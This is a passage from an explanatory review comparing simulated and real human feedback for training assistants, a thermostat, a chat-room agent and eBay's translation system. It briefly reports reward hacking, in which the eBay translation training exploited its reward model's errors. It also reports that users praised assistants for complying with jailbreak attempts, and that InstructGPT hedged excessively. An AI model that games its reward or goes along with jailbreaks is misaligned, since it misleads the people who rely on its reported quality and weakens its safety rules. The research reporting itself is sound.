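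Finally, the correlations measure only whether simulated and human ratings rise and fall together. Adding two points to every simulated rating would not change the correlation. Dou and colleagues also adjusted the human ratings to remove differences in how generous the workers were, so the study tests whether simulation can rank assistants, not whether it can predict their scores.

### Training on simulated users and testing on people

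Two studies trained assistants with simulated users and then asked people to judge the assistants. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer a person's tastes from a few preference labels and adapt its answers. Collecting labels from enough people would have been difficult, so they invented 1,500 people of various ages, genders and locations and had a language model choose answers for them.

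Many of the invented people's descriptions were too vague to show, for example, whether the person would prefer a vegan recipe, so the labels contradicted each other. In such cases, Singh and colleagues had a model pick an answer at random and add a matching detail to the description, which made later choices more consistent. They then tested the trained model on 50 real people, who each labelled some pairs of answers before judging its responses to 11 new questions.

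The other study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the user's messages. Its assistants all started from the same small model, and the same judges scored their practice conversations, so only the simulated user differed. One simulated user was an ordinary model told to play a user, and another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat. The final test involved 283 people.

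The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the model it started from. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Trained with | Win rate, LLM judges | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user (Suh and colleagues) | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users' messages (Suh and colleagues) | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Invented people's preferences (Singh and colleagues) | 82.6% | 68.2% |

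People saw less improvement in every case, and almost none in the first. They may simply be less consistent judges, so this does not prove that the assistants served them worse than the simulation suggested. Flipping 22% of judgments at random would lower 82.6% to 68.2%. The tests also differed in other ways. Singh and colleagues left out comparisons where swapping the order of the answers changed the LLM judge's verdict, which would have removed many close calls. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the LLM judges scored single replies in recorded conversations, while people chatted with the assistants.

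It is also unclear how much of the 68.2% came from personalisation. In the simulated test, a standard training method called IPO beat the starting model 72.4% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from answers that nearly everyone would prefer. The human test did not include IPO.

The results of Suh and colleagues are better evidence that a simulator's behaviour matters, because little else varied. Training the simulator on real users' messages helped most with open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and made no significant difference to maths or coding, where the answer depends less on the conversation. Using a larger simulator produced a better assistant only when the simulator was trained on real messages, not when it was just told to play a user. The assistants were tiny by 2026 standards, so the effect may differ for stronger ones.

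In this study, the LLM judges and the people also agreed on which simulated user produced the better assistant, but not on how much better it was. Metcalf and colleagues similarly considered scripted teachers good enough for developing methods but a poor guide to final performance.

A simulator can rank systems correctly despite its errors if they affect all the systems about equally. This is more likely when none of the systems has trained with the simulator. An assistant that has trained with it may have adapted to its peculiarities, and will then do better in simulation than an equally good assistant that has not. This may be why *AlpacaFarm* ranked training methods correctly but greatly overrated the PPO model trained on its own simulated labels.

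Testing an assistant with a simulated user that wasn't used in its training can reveal some of its adaptation to the training simulator before any people are involved. When Suh and colleagues did this, the assistants trained with role-playing models scored much worse with a simulator trained on real messages. The assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing models.

Predicting an assistant's actual success rate still requires testing with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

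## Three early field deployments: a chat-room agent, a thermostat and a translation system

Years before chat assistants learned from their users, a few other systems did. Researchers have described three in detail: Cobot, a software character that joined an online community; the Nest, a thermostat that went on sale in 2011; and eBay's translation system for product titles. The users had their own purposes and preferences, and could stop giving feedback at any time.

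### An agent in a chat room

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world, laid out as a mansion, where users talk and act by typing. The software agent Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. It was already popular for answering questions such as who interacted most with whom. In 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues also had it act unprompted and learn from people's reactions, and *Cobot* describes what happened.

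Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic in one of four ways or start a roll call in one of two ways. (In a roll call, a local word game, someone announces, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who feels the same joins in.) Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker rewards and punishments. Cobot credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, sometimes wrongly, because people also rewarded it for answering their questions.

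Cobot kept a separate model of each user's preferences and mixed the models of whoever was in the room. This made learning faster and prevented a few enthusiasts from training Cobot for everyone. The precaution was wise because most users gave little feedback. In five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, of which 3,171 (5%) received feedback. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, an average of at most about two responses for each kind of action. For most users, Cobot's choices stayed close to random.

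Cobot did learn from its most active trainers. One user, called M in the paper, gave feedback on 594 actions, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for M 99% of the time. User S gave feedback on only 69 actions, and Cobot learned to comment on the room for S 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

### Boredom or satisfaction?

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even from M and S, whose tastes it had learned. A rising average reward is the usual sign that a reinforcement learner is improving. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them at first could later irritate them. And once Cobot behaved as a user wished, the user had little reason to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

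The data support the second reason better. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) also plots the total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike. If users had come to dislike Cobot's actions, we would expect punishments to replace some of the rewards and keep this total up. But the total also fell, for M, for S and for all users together. The evidence that people grew bored over the months comes mostly from the researchers' own experience of LambdaMOO, and they admit the effect is hard to quantify.

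There is some evidence of short-term boredom. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had just been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot could learn this because it tracked recent roll calls. It had no record of how stale an action had become over several months, so it could not have learned to predict that kind of boredom.

Less feedback does not prove that users were satisfied, though. M may have tired of training Cobot, or visited less often. Cobot's choices closely matched the rewards M had given, but we can't tell from this whether M still wanted roll calls in the fifth month. Withholding roll calls for a week, like having the cartoon dog forget a step it had mastered, would have helped settle the question.

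Scripted teachers do not have this problem, because they never stop giving feedback. A developer who judged Cobot by its average reward would have concluded that five months of training had made it worse.

### A favour to a guest

A Nest thermostat infers what its users want from the temperatures they set and when they set them. Users don't rate it. The original model took about a week to build a schedule and then kept revising it. It also switched to an energy-saving temperature when its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

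For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 American households, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. One man was happy with his Nest in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had disliked the heat when she visited, so he had turned the temperature down. The thermostat then added the cooler setting to its schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said.

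The thermostat recorded changes in temperature but not the reasons for them, so it could not distinguish a change made to suit a guest from a lasting preference. Changes made for a guest shift the settings in the same direction throughout the visit, so the errors do not cancel out as random mistakes do.

Other users found the Nest too unresponsive. One called it "arrogant" because it would not hold the temperature chosen for that evening. These users wanted the thermostat to apply an adjustment fully that evening and, in some cases, not carry it over to the next day.

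The adjustments were harder to interpret in shared homes. Cobot had a model for each user, but the Nest had one schedule for the whole household. One man set his schedule by hand so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from his family, who he thought chose needlessly high or low temperatures. Remote control also made it easier to act on passing whims. Another participant kept an iPad by the bed and turned up the heat whenever he woke up cold.

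Users worked around the Nest's learning. After a week of playing with his new thermostat, one participant found its schedule "all over the map". He erased it and from then on made no more than three adjustments a day. Months later he deleted some temporary changes that the thermostat had saved, and it seemed to stop learning. He entered the schedule by hand and thought the problem was probably his fault.

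Such workarounds also affect what the system can learn. If someone puts up with a cold evening to avoid teaching the thermostat a bad habit, the system has no record that they were cold.

Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight said its learning did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures, much like a simulated occupant with fixed preferences. Most participants were satisfied with the Nest overall, but mainly because it was much easier to control than their old thermostats.

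Yang and Newman's study explains how the mistake arises but can't establish how common it is. Of the 19 people mainly responsible for the thermostats, 18 were men, and the participants were mostly affluent and good with technology. People with less interest in the device might have corrected its schedule less often.

A simulation of occupants could easily miss such cases. *CityLearn v2* (2024) describes a simulator for testing how buildings manage energy, which predicts thermostat adjustments from conditions such as the indoor temperature. The paper cites a case study of 20 real occupants in which seven turned the temperature up at times unrelated to any environmental variable. An occupant might do this for a guest's comfort, for example.

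Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag an adjustment as an exception, so the thermostat ignores it when learning, but they acknowledge that people may not know at the time whether a change is temporary. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) takes a related approach, using short phone surveys to ask householders why they act as they do.

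The fourth-generation Nest gives owners more control. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat can change the schedule and notify the owner, or suggest a change for the owner to accept or reject. The owner can also turn the learning off, or reset it after a change of routine. The man with the visiting daughter could reject a suggested change, but only if he read the suggestion.

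### Satisfied users of a faulty schedule

In a 2013 follow-up, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households to learn whether they still paid attention to their thermostats after 12 to 21 months of use (*Making Sustainability Sustainable*, 2014). Most now touched the thermostat only to change the temperature directly. Many had not looked at its schedule or energy history for at least six months.

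When the researchers asked them to check, people in four of the nine households found that their thermostat was not doing what they thought. One man's Nest had been cooling his empty house to 80°F at weekends, although he used 85°F on weekdays to save energy. A woman said her thermostat sensed when the family was home and knew what temperatures they liked, but her husband discovered that one of their two Nests had no schedule. Another participant said he trusted his because "it lights up when you put your hand near it" and because it was computerised.

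Yang and colleagues could ask people why they had stopped adjusting the thermostat, unlike the researchers who studied Cobot. Most were content, but some were content because they had not noticed the thermostat's faults. A developer who took the lack of adjustments as approval would have rated the thermostat highly while it wasted energy, which all of the owners had hoped to save.

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) measured how much energy is lost when people use a thermostat differently from how its designers expect, which interviews can't do. It reports two randomised experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. Some households received a smart thermostat that followed a programmed schedule, and the rest kept their old one. Official forecasts, based mainly on engineering simulations and surveys, implied savings of 1.3% on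 electricity and 4.0% on gas. The measured savings over 18 months were 0.09% and 1.70%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

People overrode the programmed temperature about 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. Households that chose efficient settings saved about as much as the forecasts predicted. But these households may have differed in other ways, so their savings don't prove that overrides caused the shortfall.

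This experiment suggests how much ambiguous feedback a learning thermostat would have to interpret. At 1.7 overrides a day, it would receive about 12 in its first week. The experiment did not test reward learning itself, because its thermostats did not learn.

### Star ratings on eBay

The eBay study comes closest to a direct comparison of simulated and real feedback. eBay translated English product titles for Spanish-speaking shoppers. When shoppers moved the mouse over a title, they saw the original text and a prompt to rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles for *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* Earlier attempts to train translation systems on this kind of feedback had only simulated it.

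Three bilingual experts also rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience of buying it, and some may have given bad ratings on purpose.

The experts hardly agreed with each other either (kappa = 0.12). Unreliable expert ratings would hide some of any agreement between experts and shoppers, so the missing correlation is weaker evidence against the shoppers' ratings. The experts' low agreement also suggests that the task was hard. Many product titles are strings of keywords, and it is not obvious whether a translation of one deserves three stars or four.

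Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the star ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with real ratings it had not seen. A similar model trained on simulated ratings reached 0.88. The simulated ratings came from BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

They also used both kinds of rating to train the translation system itself. The table gives the BLEU scores of the resulting translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

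| Training | Simulated ratings | Real star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Learn from the ratings directly | 30.19 | 28.19 |
| The same, with the ratings shuffled | 28.20 | 28.19 |
| Learn with the help of a reward model | 31.11 | 28.41 |

Shuffling the ratings among the translations removed the improvement from simulated ratings but made no difference with real star ratings, so the system had learned nothing useful from the real ones.

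Training with the reward model raised the system's predicted star rating, but it also raised the number of edits needed to match human translations, from about 58 per 100 words to 64. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults. Training had therefore exploited the reward model's errors, which is a case of reward hacking.

The comparison favours simulation in two ways. BLEU both produced the simulated ratings and scored the final translations, just as scripted teachers and their robots use the same official reward. The two sets of ratings also covered translations from different systems. Neither difference explains why shuffling the star ratings had no effect on the score.

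### Why search queries worked better

Kreutzer and colleagues also collected feedback from shoppers without asking them for ratings. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the system stored that title with the original query. After removing cases where the query or search had probably gone wrong, the researchers had 164,065 examples.

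The translation system's developers assumed that a good translation would use the shopper's own words, so during training they rewarded the system for each word that matched the search query. For instance, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". The title scored 0.5 because it contained only one of the two query words.

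The system needed ordinary training on whole titles alongside this reward. With the reward alone, it would have learned to output only the query words, another case of reward hacking.

| Trained on | BLEU | Edits per 100 words | Query words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 57.58 | 46.0% |
| Rated titles, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 47.97 | 62.9% |
| Clicked titles, ignoring the queries | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.2% |
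| Clicked titles, rewarding query words | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training the system on product titles, which were new to it, rather than from feedback. Training on eBay's existing translations raised its BLEU score by about 6 points even when the researchers ignored the stars and queries. Using only titles with five stars gave a score of 34.35, barely above the 34.16 for a random selection of the same size.

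Rewarding query words raised the BLEU score by 0.13 over the system trained on the same clicked titles, a small but statistically significant gain. The translations also needed about one fewer edit per 100 words and contained 5 percentage points more of the query words. The last gain is the least surprising, since the training rewarded it.

The queries were useful because they contained the words Spanish-speaking shoppers use for a product, which are part of the correct translation. A star rating gives one number for a whole title and doesn't identify the word that is wrong. After training on the queries, the system translated "drill" as "taladro" instead of "perforadora", and "attachment" as "accesorio" instead of "adjuntos", matching a human translator's choices. The click mattered mainly because it linked the query to a suitable product.

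Shoppers also had a reason to choose their search terms carefully, because they wanted to find something, whereas they gained nothing from rating a translation accurately. Implicit feedback still isn't reliable in general, since people also adjust thermostats for a purpose and the Nest misinterpreted their adjustments. A search query is easier to interpret because it names what the shopper wants.

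In the eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the new translations with human translations and past queries, but did not test whether the new ones helped shoppers. They left regular updates of the live system for future work. An A/B test could have checked whether shoppers found what they were looking for more often.

Ratings can work under better conditions. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Riezler, 2019) describes another study in which 800 ratings on a five-point scale improved a translation system by more than 1 BLEU point. The researchers adjusted for how generous each rater was and removed raters who contradicted themselves. Most of eBay's titles had only one rating, so there was little to check for consistency.

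### Home devices and robots since 2025

More recent home trials have had some of the same problems. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested a heating controller that kept learning during a 30-day trial. Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times. Two of those times, the room was at 18°C, exactly the temperature they had said they preferred at that time of day.

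A simulated occupant with the stated preferences would have had no complaint on those two occasions. There were also too few surveys to show much about the rest of the month. A standard comfort formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied under the learning controller, compared with 7.3% under a constant setting. The occupants may have been comfortable anyway, or they may have been uncomfortable and not bothered to report it.

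*StARS* (2026) observes that many methods for adapting robots to individual users still assume that users will interact often, answer questions, or give immediate feedback. Most of Cobot's users gave less feedback than these methods assume.

Researchers also have little evidence about how people teach robots at home. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of non-experts teaching robots have mostly taken place in laboratories, with a robotics experimenter present. They plan to have caregivers of older adults teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits to a house on their university's campus. The caregivers will get automated guidance but no live expert help, and they will choose the tasks themselves on the last visit.

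Moorman and colleagues have published a plan for their study but no results. The study should show whether people can teach a robot what they want without an expert's help. It is less likely to detect the loss of interest found among Nest owners, which developed over months in their homes.

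## Paid annotators' judgements compared with the reactions of assistant users

eBay's shoppers and the owners of learning thermostats reacted to results they had asked for themselves. Early chat assistants learned mostly from people who judged answers as a job. Two papers from 2022 describe how OpenAI and Anthropic collected those judgements.

### Judging on a customer's behalf

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI selected people who were good at spotting sensitive or harmful content and who tended to agree with the researchers. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 preference labels, one for each pair. Most of the requests came from customers trying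 out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

The contractors had to work out what the customer wanted from the request alone, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could guess wrong. The contractors also couldn't see how the customer would use an answer. At first they had to say whether each answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped this question because it took too much speculation.

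The instructions determined part of what counted as a good answer. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. They were also told to reward humility about what one can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately.

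The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers also hired a second group, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. This group agreed with each other 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of the 40 people in the first group. But nobody asked the customers to judge the answers, so we can't tell whether they would have made the same choices.

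### Requests written for the job

Anthropic had annotators both write the requests and judge the replies for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Workers from Upwork and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chatted with a language model about any task it could do in text. At each turn they picked the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The dataset, HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

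Workers in this design write the requests themselves, so they don't have to guess what the requests mean. But they write them as part of a job, and a worker who asks for a travel plan may not intend to travel. The researchers discouraged repetition, and thought that experienced workers might have turned to more obscure topics as a result. Early in the project, about 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data.

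Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for lighter checking. They chose which workers to keep based on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and did not filter them by their labels. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

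If all the disagreement came from random slips, and everyone slipped equally often, each person would choose the wrong answer about a quarter of the time at 63% agreement and about one time in six at InstructGPT's 73%. By the formula for random label flips, researchers would then need about 3.8 times as many labels as with perfect judges at 63% agreement, and 2.2 times as many at 73%. Bai and colleagues had enough labels to make up for this. Their largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as we would expect if many of the slips cancelled out.

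Other errors followed a pattern. The instructions included the statement "lying isn't helpful", but the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In one test, the reward model scored a confident, subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing. However, the researchers had written both replies by hand, and had trained the reward model only on replies by language models.

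Crowdworkers in a more recent study also disagreed a lot. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 assistant replies, with about five workers per reply. On a scale like kappa's, agreement between one worker's scores and the average of the other workers' scores was 0.32. For OpenAI's o3 model, agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. A consistent judge usually matches an average better than an erratic one, so this is good evidence that o3 was more consistent than a single worker. These figures don't show whether the workers or o3 judged the replies as the assistant's users would have.

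### What users leave behind

Researchers outside the large companies mostly study users' reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains the chats of people who got free access to GPT models in return for their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) consider WildChat closer to everyday needs than LMSYS. LMSYS conversations are shorter and include more odd or ill-defined tasks, because many visitors come to test the models.

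*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices instead of messages. Its free code-editor add-on suggests two ways to continue the code and records which one the programmer accepts.

| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF | WildChat | Copilot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | About 40 screened contractors | Crowdworkers, a few of whom did most of the work | Anyone who used the free chatbot | 1,642 programmers |
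| Whose request | Mostly customers' | Their own, written for the job | Their own | Their own |
| Instructions | Detailed | Brief | None on how to judge | How to use the add-on |
| Pay | Yes | Yes, by the task or by the hour | Free use of GPT models | Free use of ten models |
| Coverage | Every request except unclear ones | Every turn of a conversation | Only replies that users chose to react to | 11,604 votes on 4.5 million suggestions |
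| What researchers can check | Agreement between contractors | Workers' writing, and agreement with researchers | What users wrote next, but not why others left | Which suggestion the programmer accepted, and how quickly |

Users' requests are also more varied than those in some paid datasets. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 500 examples from each of three datasets and used a program to convert each example into a list of numbers, with texts of similar meaning getting similar lists. The average distance between two lists was 0.865 in WildChat and 0.751 in HH-RLHF. An average of 0 would mean that all the examples were alike.

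HH-RLHF may be narrow partly because of its design, since more than a quarter of its comparisons come from attempts to provoke harm. Paid annotators can also judge a wide range of requests, as in HelpSteer2, another annotated dataset, which scored 0.848, almost as high as WildChat.

Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% returned to the same task with some feedback on the last answer. Another 5% repeated the request without feedback, and only 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages returned to the same task with feedback.

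This last figure describes a minority of users, because the average conversation had only about 2.5 turns. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because satisfied people often leave. Late messages therefore come disproportionately from people who still don't have what they want, which is another case of selective response. An assistant could look bad in these messages even if its first answer satisfied most users.

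### A corrected answer or a changed wish

A user may send a follow-up message to correct an answer that did not do what they asked, or because they now want something else. The next answer should change in both cases, but only a correction shows that the first answer should have been different. A system that trains on follow-ups therefore has to distinguish corrections from new requests.

Some messages both correct an answer and change the request. One WildChat user asked for "a 2000 word essay", got roughly 1,500 words and replied "i said 2000 + word". This corrects the essay's length, but it also raises the target from 2,000 words to more than 2,000. Other messages are hard to classify. One user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, and then how its different social classes saw the custom. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback on the first answer. It could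 equally be a new question, in which case nothing was wrong with the first answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They used a language model to judge whether each complaint in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who makes the same request. It judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgements.

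The other half of the complaints still have some use. The pasta user may have been vegan and forgotten to say so, in which case an assistant that remembers this will give better recipes in future. Or the user may have just learned that a vegan friend is coming to dinner. If the assistant then remembered the user as vegan, it would make the same mistake as the thermostat that permanently kept a setting meant for a guest. The user's message is the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to ask which is true.

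Paid annotators mostly avoid this problem because they compare answers to the same request at the same moment. They can misread the request, but it doesn't change between the two answers.

### Is user feedback too noisy to train on?

Liu and colleagues think users' reactions are useful for understanding users but are noisy training data. They read 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat and marked every message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. Complaints were common in later turns and praise was rare.

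Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. When Liu and colleagues read some of these exchanges, they found users praising the assistant for going along with requests it should have refused. Some were trying to "jailbreak" it, or get it to ignore its safety rules. A system that learned to repeat praised answers could learn to go along with such requests too. But in WildChat, the requests that drew praise had the highest average quality, so the danger depends on who is using the system and why.

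These comparisons relied on GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in thousands of conversations. In conversations that people had marked by hand, it missed 64% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the noise therefore came from its errors rather than from the users.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral. In most versions, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to users' requests and the small models learned to imitate those answers. The table shows the results of training on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to both, and higher scores are better.

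| What the model learned from | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised answers to repeat, criticised ones to avoid | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained, written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
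| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint to GPT-4o-mini raised both models' scores on the short questions and lowered them on the complex ones. Training on LMSYS conversations had similar effects, except that Mistral's score on the short questions did not rise.

Users changing their minds could explain part of the drop. The small model is trained on the original request paired with an answer that fits the user's later complaint. If someone asked for a pasta recipe and then for a vegan version, the model learns to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe. WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

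Another of their results fits this explanation. They used a reward model to compare the WildChat answers written with and without the complaint. The model scored the answer written with the complaint higher 9% of the time when given only the original request, and 44% of the time when also given the complaint. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from judging the answers against a request that the user had since revised. But even when the model was given the complaint, the answers written with it lost slightly more often than they won.

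### The case for the defence

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback is valuable and that automated judges fail to detect its benefits. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that should apply to everyone. A language model then revised each criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Another model checked whether each revision had resolved the problem.

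They ran the same test on 2,000 answers with planted errors. A language model planted the errors in good answers to hard questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential condition. It also wrote the feedback pointing out each error.

| | Large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Real complaints:** resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
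| Resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the repaired answer | 34% | 54% |
| **Planted errors:** resolved without feedback | 86% | 43% |
| Resolved with feedback | 96% | 78% |
| Judge preferred the repaired answer | 55% | 81% |

The judge in the table was a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared the two revisions. Its figures cover only the cases in which the revision with feedback had resolved the problem and the other had not, so it should have preferred the repaired answer every time. (A tie counts as a mistake.)

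The planted errors are the better evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. People who checked a sample of the repairs agreed well with the automated verdicts (kappa = 0.81). When the judge compared an intact answer with a version that differed only in the planted error, it chose the intact one about 97% of the time or more. It had trouble only when both answers had been revised, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues find that changes of style swayed it.

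But this feedback was better than what users provide. The model that planted each error also described it, so the feedback was accurate and usually explained the fix. On a smaller set, the small model fixed 60% of the errors when told only that something was wrong, compared with 49% without any feedback. That is encouraging because real users are often vague, but they can also be mistaken.

The results on real complaints are much less certain. People agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts on whether a revision had resolved the complaint (kappa = 0.24), and all the table's figures for real complaints depend on those verdicts. The test also favours feedback by design, because a model that has seen a complaint will naturally satisfy it more often than one that has to guess it. The test shows that the model can act on a complaint, but not that the new answer would be better for other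 people with the same request.

The judge was given the request but not the complaint. If the complaint reflected one user's taste, and the filter for such cases missed it, the judge may have been right to prefer the unrepaired answer.

Finally, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, though they expect their findings to hold for training too. A biased judge could have hidden some of the benefit in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. But GPT-4 scored both benchmarks in those experiments with the same instructions, and complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. A general bias against answers that use feedback would not produce that pattern.

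### Training on filtered conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on users' complaints and got better results. Whenever a WildChat user returned to a task with feedback, the model used that feedback to rewrite the earlier answer. The researchers then trained it to favour the rewrite over the original. They also gave it a short summary of what that user seemed to like, based on the user's past conversations.

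As a test, o3 compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users, taking each user's apparent preferences into account. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time and the trained one 52.0%. A version trained on rewrites made without seeing the feedback won 46.3%. So the content of the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained, and other parts of the training for the rest. On two standard benchmarks, the feedback added about one point or less.

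Ten people also compared the answers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 73% of the time. They did not compare the trained model with the version trained without feedback, so we can't tell from their judgements how much the feedback helped. They judged conversations that other people had started, much as paid annotators do.

In a separate comparison, training improved the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering and by only 2.5 without it, which supports the view that raw feedback is noisy. One filter removed every rewrite that a reward model scored lower than the original answer. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about automated judges, this filter must also have discarded some real improvements, but it evidently removed more bad examples than good ones.

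The researchers did not want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go with them. This may have added noise, because each complaint was originally about a different answer from the one the model learned to improve.

Jin and colleagues also report that feedback raised the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that test were simulated by a program that pointed to the first wrong step in a solution to a maths problem, which human annotators had already marked. The gain is good evidence that feedback helps when it is as accurate as annotators' labels.

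### Finding the careful users

Companies can check paid annotators by slipping in questions with known answers, or by asking the same question twice. Neither works well with users, who ask their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a check based on the side-by-side answers that ChatGPT sometimes offers. Two different models would write the answers, one of them known to be stronger. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while people who click at random will pick it half the time. The rule is

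P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + a(m − 1/2)

Here m is how often a fully attentive judge would pick the stronger model, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If m is 0.74, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks the stronger model 55% of the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and discards the least attentive users' labels.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Keeping only the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points in the four main tests. When the two answers came from the same model, the method could not separate careful users from careless ones and brought no improvement.

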